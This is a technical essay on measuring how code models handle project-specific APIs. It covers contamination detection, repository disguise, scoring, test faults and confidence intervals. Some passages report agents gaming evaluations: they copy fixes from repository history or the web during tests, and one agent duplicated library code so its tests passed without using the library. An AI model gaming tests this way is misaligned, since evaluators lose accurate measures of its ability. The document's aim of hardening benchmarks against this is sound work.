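Tang and colleagues attribute junit-framework's 10% rate to patterns common in all public code, so a rate above zero doesn't prove exposure. Whether a repository falls below the 20% threshold also depends on which model's rate is used. Of the 19 repositories in the published table, 11 are below 20% on the average of the two models, but only four are below it for both. lazygit would pass on its average of 11.5%, although Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 23.1%. A benchmark that compares models should probe every model it tests and apply the threshold to the highest rate.

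Twenty snippets is also a small sample, so a repository with a true rate of 30% has about an 11% chance of scoring below 20%. Some published rates, such as 5 out of 12, are impossible with 20 snippets, so some samples were even smaller.

In a benchmark of project-specific APIs, the evaluator of the hotel program should show the model the start of `payment_processing.py`, rather than build files, and check whether it writes `process_payment` with the right parameters. The evaluator should leave out passages that reveal the next name.

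OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified probed models more persistently. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, tests and human-written fix. It had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each answer. One judge model rated how much new task-specific information each answer contained, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning.

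All three models recalled some fixes or task details. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, wrote out the old and new patterns for checking usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login method shouldn't query the database "when username is None" and produced the new line `if username is None or password is None`. The password check is better evidence of memory than the username check, which anyone could infer from the hint.

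Another of OpenAI's examples is closer to an API test. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. OpenAI traced this detail to the release notes, so a model can learn part of an API without memorising its implementation.

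OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated one in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. People revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue gradually, starting with the broadest information, to a model that had no access to the repository. Human experts then looked for correct details in the model's answers that the prompts hadn't contained. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the fix or tests on more than 18%.

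The 65% figure is harder to interpret because it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function. A model that knows Django well could often infer that name from the issue. Repeating the probe on code added to the same project after the cutoff would show how often a model succeeds by guessing.

An evaluator can also look for memorised code in a model's finished answers. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which agents build whole projects from a specification, measures the share of 12-token sequences in the new code that also occur in the original repository. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. Even with high overlap, a project was far from guaranteed to pass.

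This check uses few enough resources to run on every submission. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench datasets for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. But Wu and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same fix by reasoning, or remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. For a one-line API call, a match is very weak evidence of memorisation, because nearly all correct answers have the same text.

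A more basic weakness of all recall probes is that a model may have learned from code it can't or won't recite. GPT-4o's rate of zero on beego could mean that it never trained on the framework, or only that this prompt failed to bring the text out. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the code is new to the model, though a high rate is good evidence of exposure.

### How BenchChecker calculates a p-value

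BenchChecker tries to make recall probes more sensitive by choosing the passages carefully and treating the results statistically. It looks for words that meet three conditions:

- They occur in repeated patterns within the repository, because models memorise repeated text more easily.
- They are rare in other repositories, so general knowledge of code is unlikely to supply them.
- They are hard to guess from the text before them, as judged by a small language model.

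Suppose many tests in the hotel project call `reset_bookings()` and then `seed_minibar()`. The query would be the text up to the end of the first call, and the target would be `seed_minibar`. BenchChecker collects many answers from the model and records a hit if any contains the exact target.

Even a model that has never seen the repository will get some hits by luck. Let P₀ be the chance of this for one query. Wu and colleagues estimate it from repositories outside the training data where they can, and found that values of about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java worked best. If the model gets k hits from n queries, the p-value is the chance of getting at least that many by luck:

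p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n.

With 20 queries and P₀ = 0.1, we would expect two hits by chance. Four hits give p = 0.13 and five give p = 0.04, so five would be enough to flag the repository at the usual 0.05 level. Zero hits give p = 1.

These probabilities are approximate. The formula assumes that each query is an independent trial, but snippets from one repository often resemble each other, so a model that gets one right is more likely to get the next. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicates to reduce this problem. They also give more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words, which the formula doesn't account for, and they describe the p-value as a score for the strength of the evidence.

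A repository can be flagged even if a particular fix wasn't in the training data, so a second stage looks at the project as it stood just before the cutoff. If the fix was still there, BenchChecker treats the task as contaminated, because training sets usually include recent copies. An evaluator could do the same for an API by checking whether `process_payment` already existed with its current parameters just before the cutoff.

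Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on six bug-fixing benchmarks, using three open models whose training data they treated as known. They report AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen contaminated task above a clean one. BenchChecker scored about 0.9, while four older methods, which need the probabilities a model assigns to each token, mostly scored around 0.5, no better than guessing.

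The validation is flawed because the labels for two of its three models, StarCoder and CodeGen2, can only be approximate. According to the paper, all three models trained on The Stack v2, a code collection that runs to September 2023, but these two came out in May of that year. StarCoder2, which did train on the collection, gave similar results.

Removing the tasks that BenchChecker flagged lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best submission using GPT-4 fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, and the best using GPT-5 fell from 71.8% to 64.4%. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the remaining tasks are mostly ones whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote, and these could be harder. Among tasks that Verified's reviewers expected to take 15 to 60 minutes, GPT-5 scored 68.6% before the removal and 67.1% after it.

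### What BenchChecker found in RepoBench

RepoBench has a version built from repositories created between October and December 2023, to reduce contamination. Wu and colleagues ran BenchChecker on 580 of these repositories with three models whose reported cutoffs were mostly earlier. At p below 0.05, BenchChecker flagged 78 repositories for CodeLlama-34B, 82 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o.

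Some flags should occur by chance. If the p-values for unseen repositories were uniform (equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1), about 5% of the 580, or 29, would be below 0.05. The observed numbers are more than twice that.

The p-values are not uniform, however. For each model, between 278 and 292 repositories, about half the total, had a p-value of 1.0, whereas a uniform distribution would put almost none there. This is normal when many repositories have few queries. With seven queries and P₀ = 0.1, for example, an unseen repository has a 48% chance of producing no hits. It would need at least three hits to be flagged, which has a probability of 2.6%. If every repository were like this, chance would produce about 15 flags instead of 29.

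By this reasoning, 29 overestimates what chance would produce, so the result is stronger than it appears from the simple comparison. This holds only if the hits are independent and P₀ is right for every repository. If similar snippets produce hits in clusters, some repositories will have many hits and others none, even if the model wasn't trained on any of them. That would also create the pile-up at 1.0 and an excess below 0.05.

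In the validation experiment, 90.3% of the post-cutoff repositories that BenchChecker wrongly flagged contained code reused from older projects. The same is probably true of many flagged RepoBench repositories, such as the collection of Java teaching projects. So a flag often means that the model was trained on some of the code in a repository, even though the repository itself is new.

The boilerplate a model recognizes may not include the APIs under test. BenchChecker also counts repeated licence notices and comments, which don't show how to call a function. A benchmark designer should check the text that triggered each flag and drop the repository if that text includes the repository's own functions or classes.

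Exact-match scores on RepoBench were up to 60% higher for flagged repositories than for unseen ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to training on the flagged repositories. More predictable code in those repositories could also explain it, since such code would make both the probes and the benchmark tasks easier.

BenchChecker is poorly suited to small projects, which may not contain enough repeated patterns to supply many queries. It also misses what a model has learned from discussions of the code. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on Stack Overflow questions about real repositories, and some of their answers repeated the accepted ones almost word for word. A model could similarly learn how to call an API from a forum or an issue tracker, and a search for memorised code might miss this.

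### Disguising the repository

Instead of asking what a model remembers, an evaluator can make the memory less useful and see whether the score falls. Zan and colleagues did this by hand when they turned Pandas into Monkey. Chen and colleagues automated the idea for whole repositories with a system called SchrodingerRepo, which makes four changes:

1. **Problem statement.** A language model rewrites the issue in different words, and another checks that it still contains everything the task needs.
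2. **Names.** The system renames the project's own files, functions, classes and variables but leaves Python's built-in names and outside libraries alone. It splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. `QuerySet`, for example, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names that contain `Query` can use `Ledger` too.
3. **Order.** It shuffles functions and classes within a file, while keeping any definition that another one needs at loading time ahead of it.
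4. **Implementation.** A model rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

The new names exist only in what the agent sees. The system translates files into the new names when the agent opens them and translates the agent's commands back into the original names. Each run can use a different random set of names. The third and fourth changes alter the files themselves, so Chen and colleagues ran the tests on each altered repository. They kept a repository only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed.

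The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved. The first three models attempted all 500 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 with the strongest evidence of leakage.

| Model | Original | All four changes | Fall in points | Fall from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
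| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | – |

On the full benchmark, scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. The largest fall, 14.4 points, was on tasks selected for leakage, so it isn't comparable with the rest. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change for all three models tested on it. The other changes each lowered scores by 0 to 3.4 points.

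The agents also worked longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 100 actions per task instead of 46, and it used over 80% of the extra actions to find and read code. In one Django task with the original names, an agent searched for a familiar method name and found the right file almost immediately. With the new names, it took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same fix.

These results alone don't show that the models relied on memory, because the disguise may simply make code harder to understand. `QuerySet` is a good name for a class that represents a database query and `LedgerSuite` is a bad one, so a programmer who had never heard of Django would probably also work more slowly with `LedgerSuite`.

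Chen and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The disguise increased the number of actions it took by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If bad names were the main cause of the earlier fall in score, they should have lowered the score on the new tasks too. The argument that models were using memorised knowledge depends on this comparison.

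One model and 19 solved tasks are weak support for that conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini solved 24% fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide in such a small sample. The new tasks were also much harder for the model, and the few it solved may have needed little searching. The control makes memory a more likely explanation, but a larger control with several models and tasks of similar difficulty would be much more convincing.

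The tasks in the control were new, but some came from older repositories. Chen and colleagues noticed that the extra work was greater in old, widely used repositories, which the model was more likely to know. The best control for a test of unseen APIs would be a project written from scratch. An evaluator could test the model on the hotel program with its original names and again with poor substitutes. Any fall in performance would measure the effect of the names themselves, and the evaluator could compare it with the fall on a public project.

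As with the renamed Pandas problems, a strong model may still recognize the altered code, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the code was new to the model.

### Comparing public tasks with matched private ones

Evaluators with access to unpublished tasks can compare a model's scores on public and private sets directly. Jarmak defines the inflation gap for a model m as

gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control).

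The public and private tasks should be matched because, as with SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set, a lower private score may only mean that the private tasks are harder. Jarmak recommends matching repository tasks on programming language, repository size, issue style, expected fix size, dependencies and the amount of searching required. The model, tools, prompts and scoring should be identical for both sets. For API calls, it would also make sense to match the number of parameters, how easy the name is to guess and how much documentation the model receives.

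Without this matching, even a large gap is hard to interpret. Jarmak describes a comparison by Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025) in which models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on control tasks, and six times as well at finding the right file. Both sets of tasks came from popular open-source Python projects, but nobody had established that the individual issues were equally hard.

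A higher score on familiar repositories is more informative when their tasks are likely to be harder. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collects recent issues from many repositories, including some of those in SWE-bench. The best agent solved 22.96% of the tasks from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.89% of the others. The other repositories generally had fewer files and less code, so one would expect their tasks to be easier. This result suggests that familiarity with a project helps even on new issues, though repository size is only a rough guide to difficulty and a gap of 4 points is small.

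Haimes and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match a public question-answering benchmark and required them to pass four statistical tests of similarity. Some of the 20 models they tested still scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. As Jarmak notes, this figure can't be used to correct coding scores, because exposure differs between models and between benchmarks.

You can check the matching with an older model whose training cutoff is earlier than both sets. Suppose it scores 40% on the public tasks and 34% on the private ones. It has seen neither, so the private tasks are probably harder by about 6 points. If a newer model scores 70% and 56%, its gap of 14 points is 8 more than difficulty would explain. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is less plausible when their overall scores are far apart.

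Even when the public and private sets are well matched, the gap between their scores combines several effects. The model may have trained on the tasks, on the repositories or on discussions of them. Its developers may also have kept changes to their agent because those changes raised the public score, which inflates that score without changing the model's weights. If the sets are small, a small gap is inconclusive. A private set remains useful only while it stays private, so the evaluator has to record who has had access to it and how often anyone has tested on it.

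### Answers available during the test

A model that has never seen a project can still find the answer in the repository's history or on the internet during the test. Checks on training data won't reveal this, because the fault is in the test environment.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent asked to repair a security flaw in a Go library. The description suggested that developers had fixed a similar problem before, so the agent searched the project's history before editing any code. One search found the original fix. According to the paper, blocking only the history or only web search isn't enough, because the fix can be found through either.

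Leaks like this can change published results. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that later history left in SWE-Bench Pro's public test environments had raised pass@1 by up to 6.9% for the affected models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the history.

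Evaluators can forbid these routes or remove them. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), researchers turned off web access and banned two common commands for reading repository history. If they couldn't disable the commands in an agent's settings, they searched each run's record and counted any success that had used them as a failure. This catches obvious cases, but a list of banned commands can't cover every way to read a file. It is safer to delete the later history before the test, as Tang and colleagues did for DevOps-Gym, and also keep each run's record for inspection.

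Both restrictions can take away legitimate information. Some issues link to web pages that explain the problem, and an agent without internet access can't read them. The designer can save copies of the necessary pages in the test environment, after checking that they don't contain the fix. Earlier commits are also useful, since they may explain why `process_payment` needs the guest's name. The designer should therefore delete only the later commits, including any on other branches.

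## Scoring a call to an unfamiliar API

Deleting later commits stops an agent from copying the answer, but the evaluator still has to decide which answers count as correct. The main options are to compare the answer's text with the reference solution, check the function's name, check its arguments, or run the code. Each method rejects some correct answers or accepts some wrong ones.

### Four ways to score one call

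Suppose the reference solution for a check-out task is `pp.process_payment(guest_name, payment)`. The table shows how four possible answers would score. Edit similarity is a common measure of textual closeness. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, divides by the length of the longer string, and subtracts the result from 1.

| Answer | Edit similarity | Right name | Right arguments | Works when run |
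|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pp.process_payments(guest_name, payment)` | 98% | No | Yes | No |
| `pp.process_payment(name=guest_name, payment=payment)` | 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `pp.process_payment(payment)` | 69% | Yes | No | No |
| `pp.process_payment(payment, guest_name)` | 59% | Yes | No | Depends on the function |

The first answer has the highest similarity, but it calls a function that doesn't exist. The second is correct and differs from the reference only by spelling out the parameter names. Exact match, which requires identical text, would reject all four.

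Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from RepoBench. In the first, the model's code does the same thing as the reference and differs only in the name of a loop variable, which is `image_path` in one and `ip` in the other. It gets an edit similarity of 85% and a score of 58.06 on CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure of the code. In the second, the model's code has one wrong number in a call, 64 in one version and 176 in the other, yet it scores higher, with an edit similarity of 98% and a CodeBLEU score of 76.86.

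Text similarity is a particularly bad measure for API calls, because a call is so short that one wrong character can break it. It is still popular because it takes little compute and doesn't need a working copy of the project.

### Names and arguments

APIEval, the handwritten benchmark that includes the hotel program, scores the two parts of a call separately. Call accuracy is the share of answers with the expected function name, regardless of the arguments. Argument matching is the share with the expected arguments, and it accepts different expressions that have the same effect. The table gives both scores for two models using the signature-lookup tool that Nashid and colleagues built.

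| Task | Model | Python names | Python arguments | Java names | Java arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a call | GPT-3.5 | 73.9% | 65.5% | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| Complete a call | GPT-4 | 81.5% | 66.4% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
| Answer a request in words | GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 57.8% | 74.4% | 63.2% |
| Answer a request in words | GPT-4 | 71.9% | 53.3% | 79.7% | 73.2% |

On Python completion, GPT-4 leads by 7.6 points on names and by 0.9 points on arguments. The percentages are consistent with a set of 119 Python tasks, so the 0.9-point lead is a single task. Scoring only names would make GPT-4 look clearly better at these calls, even though it produced almost no more usable ones. In Java, its lead holds up on both measures, possibly because Java signatures always state the parameter types, while the tool could collect types in Python only where the programmer had written them down.

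A model that picks the wrong function will usually get the arguments wrong too, so the argument score partly reflects whether it picked the right function. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using two tasks. The model fills in a missing method name, such as `get`, in one task, and is given the method name and fills in only the arguments, such as `url`, in the other. The paper scores only the missing piece, by exact match, so the surrounding code can't inflate the result. For the hotel program, a scorer should also parse the call and treat `payment` and `payment=payment` as the same argument.

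### Running the call

Scoring by execution gives credit to any answer that works, however the model wrote it. It also catches mistakes that a check of the function's name and arguments would miss. In an example from *To See is Not to Master*, a model has to multiply an array by a number with the ndonnx library and writes `ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)`. The function exists and takes two inputs, but at least one must be an ndonnx array, so the program stops with an error. The model should have converted `x` first.

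A call can run without an error and still be wrong, though. Python doesn't enforce the types in a signature, so the swapped call in the first table might finish normally and store the guest's name where the payment should be. A test catches this mistake only if it checks the stored record. *To See is Not to Master* therefore reports both pass@k and exec@k, which counts solutions that run without an exception.

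The tests also have to depend on the code the model wrote. To check this for REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 Python projects, Liang and colleagues replace each target function with a deliberate failure, rerun the whole test suite, and keep the tests that used to pass and now fail. The same method works for a single API call. If the designer replaces the call with an error and nothing fails, the tests never reach it. A test that reaches the call may still check very little, so this is only a minimum requirement.

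### Near misses and other correct calls

Copilot's `is_course_available` is one of three near misses on APIEval that Nashid and colleagues print:

```python
is_course_active(course_id)                  # expected
is_course_available(course_id)               # generated

validate_email_address(user_details.email)   # expected
is_valid_email(user_details['email'])        # generated

display_items()                              # expected
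get_all_items()                              # generated
```

`is_course_available` is close in meaning to the right name, but the project has no such function, so the call fails. A human reviewer or a language model judge who hadn't seen the project's definitions could easily approve it. The email answer has a second fault, because it looks up `email` as a dictionary key where the project uses an attribute. In the third pair the meaning is also wrong, since getting items is different from displaying them. A name match gives none of these answers credit, which is right if the aim is to measure calls that work.

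The same rule is too strict when the model chooses another function that exists. Nashid and colleagues found that their tool sometimes produced a valid call other than the expected one when the surrounding code was ambiguous, though they say this was fairly uncommon. For example, the hotel program's `text_processing` module has both `count_words(text)` and `tokenize(text)`, which splits a text into a list of words. If the reference solution is `tp.count_words(review_text)`, a model could reasonably write `len(tp.tokenize(review_text))`. Whether that gives the same number depends on how `tokenize` treats punctuation, so the evaluator has to run the code to find out.

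If the code can't be executed, the scorer can at least check whether each name marked wrong exists in the project. Those that don't are errors and need no review. A person should review the rest, and can add them to a list of accepted answers or reword the task so that only one function fits.

### Solutions that avoid the API

Scoring by execution can pass code that never calls the API. Suppose the task is to label hotel reviews as positive or negative, and the tests use two reviews, "great room" and "dirty room". A model with no information about `sentiment_analysis` could write a few lines that search for the words "great" and "dirty", and that code would pass both tests.

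This partly explains how models in *To See is Not to Master* solved tasks without any documentation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 30.0% of the NumbaEval tasks and 27.2% of the NdonnxEval tasks at the first attempt. Some solutions did the same job with ordinary code, even though the annotators had tried to exclude tasks that allowed this. The researchers don't say how many solutions did so.

Models sometimes reimplement a function instead of calling it, even when they have its documentation. In *NOVELAPIBENCH*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) test models on recently added or changed functions in public Python libraries. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, full information about the function each task was meant to elicit. The model still wrote its own version in about 24 of 348 tasks (6.9%). After training on tasks about other APIs, it did so in one. Some of the 24 versions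 may have been wrong, so they could have added at most 6.9 percentage points to a score based on output alone.

Coding agents can do this on a larger scale. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to deliver a reusable software library, and the tests ran on a demonstration program that was supposed to use it. When the researchers disabled the library that one GPT agent had written, the program still passed all 29 tests because it contained its own copy of the code. When they disabled a Claude agent's library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Although these agents were writing a library rather than calling an unfamiliar one, an evaluator can apply the same check to API calls by replacing `process_payment` with a function that does nothing and seeing whether the solution still passes.

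### Recording calls to the target

A more direct method is to record every call to the target function while the program runs. In the hotel program, the evaluator could do it like this:

```python
import payment_processing as pp

calls = []
original = pp.process_payment

def recorder(*args, **kwargs):
    calls.append((args, kwargs))
    return original(*args, **kwargs)

pp.process_payment = recorder   # do this before loading the hotel file
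```

The program behaves as before, but `calls` now holds the arguments of each call. An empty list means the solution bypassed the API. The recording version of the function must be in place before the solution loads, because a file containing `from payment_processing import process_payment` keeps whichever version existed when it loaded.

Liu and colleagues use a fuller version of this monitor in NovelAPIBench:

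1. Wrap the target API in a recorder, including any copies that the library exposes under other module names.
2. Run the code that comes before the gap, then clear the record, so that only the model's own calls count.
3. Run the model's code and require at least one call to the target.
4. Compare the recorded calls with those of the reference solution. Every reference call needs a match.

For the last step, they run the reference solution with four different random seeds and keep only the details that stay the same. They normally compare the API's return value by its type, dimensions and a checksum of its contents. Where the return value is uninformative, as with a function that returns nothing, they compare the arguments instead. They fill in default values and ignore the exact wording of free text. Of the 2,124 tasks they screened this way, 44.8% use return values and 42.1% use arguments.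 For the remaining 13.1%, neither was useful, so the monitor confirms only that the model's code used the API.

This is good evidence that a model called the API properly, but it doesn't show that the whole program is correct, because NovelAPIBench never compares the program's later output with the reference. A solution could call `sentiment_analysis` correctly, discard the result and still pass. The monitor is best used with ordinary tests of the output.

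A monitor also counts indirect calls. If the hotel project has a helper that calls `process_payment`, a solution that uses the helper will leave a record even though the model never wrote the target call. A similar problem arose in *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write unit tests. One generated test was supposed to test `doSort` but instead called `Circle`, which happened to call `doSort`. *XREPOTEST* therefore reports an invocation rate, the share of tests whose code directly calls the right function. A benchmark of API calls can do the same by checking the solution's code as well as the monitor's record.

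### When requiring the call is unfair

Using an existing helper may well be better than calling the API directly. If a project has a `charge_guest` function that handles payments, receipts and errors, a programmer should use it, and a rule that requires a direct call to `process_payment` would penalise good work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may reject valid alternative uses of an API.

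Requiring a call to the API is also hard to defend when the API does something trivial. If `count_words` only splits a text at the spaces and counts the pieces, `len(review_text.split())` is a good answer to a request for the number of words. But `process_payment` may record the transaction or contact a bank, so code that only marks the bill as paid would be wrong even if it passed a weak test.

A designer can avoid most disputes by choosing APIs whose effects a model can't easily reproduce. Otherwise, the prompt should require the solution to use the project's existing code, which is possible without naming the function. Publishing two scores also helps, one for solutions that pass the output tests and one for those that also call the target API. The difference between them shows how often models passed the tests without calling the API.

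### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Overly strict rules of this kind are common in published benchmarks. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

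- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of the implementation that the task didn't specify, so they rejected working solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

One narrow test comes from Pylint, where the task is to make a diagram tool read type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The task description doesn't mention this name, so a solution that puts the same code in a function with any other name fails before any test runs. A wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where the developers fixed three problems at once. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

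The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI didn't check the other 362 in this audit.

OpenAI used a different procedure for the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), hence the estimate of about 30%. Again, neither group looked at tasks that the filter had passed.

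The faults include overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, all of which make a task harder than it should be. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best model had reached 80.3% on these tasks by the time of the audit. If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks were broken, only 65.9% to 72.6% were sound, so at least 7.7 to 14.4 points of that score came from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory for the rest.

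Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes any unstated interface details that the tests require. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how these benchmarks rank models, which is another reason to want its verdict on each task.

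### Why hidden names reward contamination

A test that depends on an unstated name favours models that were trained on the answer. Nobody can deduce `get_annotation` from the task description, but a model trained on Pylint's later code may reproduce it. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was the Django task with the undocumented `edit_only` parameter.

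Suppose two models are equally good at programming, and 10% of a benchmark's tasks need a hidden name that can't be guessed. If one model remembers half of those names, it could score 5 points higher, and the gap would look like a difference in skill.

Tests of project-specific APIs may depend on names that the prompt doesn't contain. If the function already exists in the repository, as `process_payment` does, an agent can find it, and finding it is part of the task. But an agent could not have looked up `get_annotation`, which didn't exist until the developers wrote their fix. If the tests need a new function with a particular name, the task description should give the name and the parameters. Alternatively, the tests can call only existing functions, which leaves the model free to organise its own code.

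A simple way to check the tests is to give the task description and the original repository to a programmer who hasn't seen the reference solution. If the programmer's code does what the description asks but still fails, the tests are probably at fault. A strong model can do some of this work more cheaply. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each NovelAPIBench task with full information about the API and dropped the 299 of 2,124 tasks that it failed in all three attempts. This method removes fair but difficult tasks along with the faulty ones.

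### Reference solutions that fail their own tests

In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions for 1,825 DevEval tasks and found that 209 (11.5%) didn't pass. They attribute the failures to DevEval's lack of a standard isolated environment for running the tests. The tasks may have been sound when the benchmark came out, and the same solutions might pass on another machine with different package versions.

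The study counted the 209 tasks that could not be passed in its environment as failures for every method. This is fair within the study, but it limits every method's score to 88.5%. The study's own method scored 47.25% at best, or about 53.4% of the tasks that could be passed. A later study with a better environment could report a gain of several points even if the model had not improved.

Evaluators should run every reference solution in the final test environment just before testing any models, and repeat the run several times to catch tests that fail at random. They should then exclude the tasks that fail and publish the list. Running the tests with the target function left empty is also useful, because a task that passes without an implementation doesn't measure whether a model can write one.

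### How precise the score is

Even with perfect tests, a score is only an estimate, because a different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different result. Suppose a model gets 80% on 272 completion tasks, the number in APIEval. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 272) ≈ 0.0243.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is ±4.8 points.

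But the tasks come from only 14 applications, and results from the same application tend to be alike. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two tasks from the same application are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all the tasks in an application succeed or fail together. With m tasks in each application, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

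1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the tasks are spread evenly and ρ is 0.1, then m is 272/14 ≈ 19.4, and the design effect is 1 + 18.4 × 0.1 ≈ 2.84. The interval widens by a factor of √2.84 ≈ 1.69, to ±8.0 points, so the 272 tasks give about as much precision as 96 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is invented for this example, and a real evaluation should estimate ρ from the results.

A designer with money for a larger benchmark would therefore gain more precision by adding applications than by adding tasks to the existing ones. Under the same assumptions, doubling the number of tasks in the same 14 applications would narrow the interval only from ±8.0 to ±7.4 points. Spreading the new tasks over 14 new applications would narrow it to ±5.7.

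Liu and colleagues account for related tasks in NovelAPIBench with the cluster bootstrap. They draw APIs at random with replacement, take all the tasks for each API drawn, and recalculate the score. The spread of the scores over many repetitions gives the interval, without assuming a value for ρ. The same method gives intervals for differences between models. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on other APIs raised its score on the 348 tasks by 11.5 points, with an interval of 6.8 to 16.4, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

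The clusters may still be too small. The main version of NovelAPIBench has 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs, but 39% of the tasks come from just two libraries, diffusers and transformers. APIs from one library share conventions, so a model that handles one well may also handle the others well. Resampling whole libraries would be a safer way to estimate how a model would do on a library outside the benchmark, and the intervals would probably be wider. The equivalent for APIEval is to resample whole applications, but there are only 14, so the interval itself would be rough.

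## Finding out why the model failed

Even a precise score counts every failure the same. If a model wrongly writes `tp.analyze(review_text)`, it may never have received the right name, a search tool may have fetched the wrong file, or the right name may have been in the prompt. These failures need different fixes, because a better search tool won't help a model that doesn't use the search results.

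### Four runs of the same tasks

An evaluator can separate the causes by running the same tasks several times and changing only the information the model gets. For the hotel program's review task, the runs would look like this:

| Run | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| No API information | A request to label a review as positive or negative, with none of the project's code |
| Open file | The request and `hotel_management_system.py` up to the cursor |
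| Retrieved information | The open file and whatever a search tool picks from the rest of the project |
| Oracle context | The open file and the definition of `sentiment_analysis` |

Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 tasks with no information, 30 with the open file, 55 with the search tool and 75 with the oracle context. The oracle context adds 45 solved tasks over the open file, so those 45 open-file failures came from missing knowledge. The search tool fixed 25 of them but not the other 20. The last 25 tasks fail even with the right definition in the prompt, so the model failed to use the API correctly, unless the definition left something out or the tests reject good answers. The 10 tasks solved with no information are also worth checking, because the model must have guessed the API, remembered it or done without it.

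The totals are more reliable than the diagnosis of any single task. If a model has an even chance of solving a task regardless of what it reads, it will fail the retrieval run and pass the oracle run a quarter of the time, and the task will look like a retrieval failure. Sampling several answers per task in each run reduces this problem.

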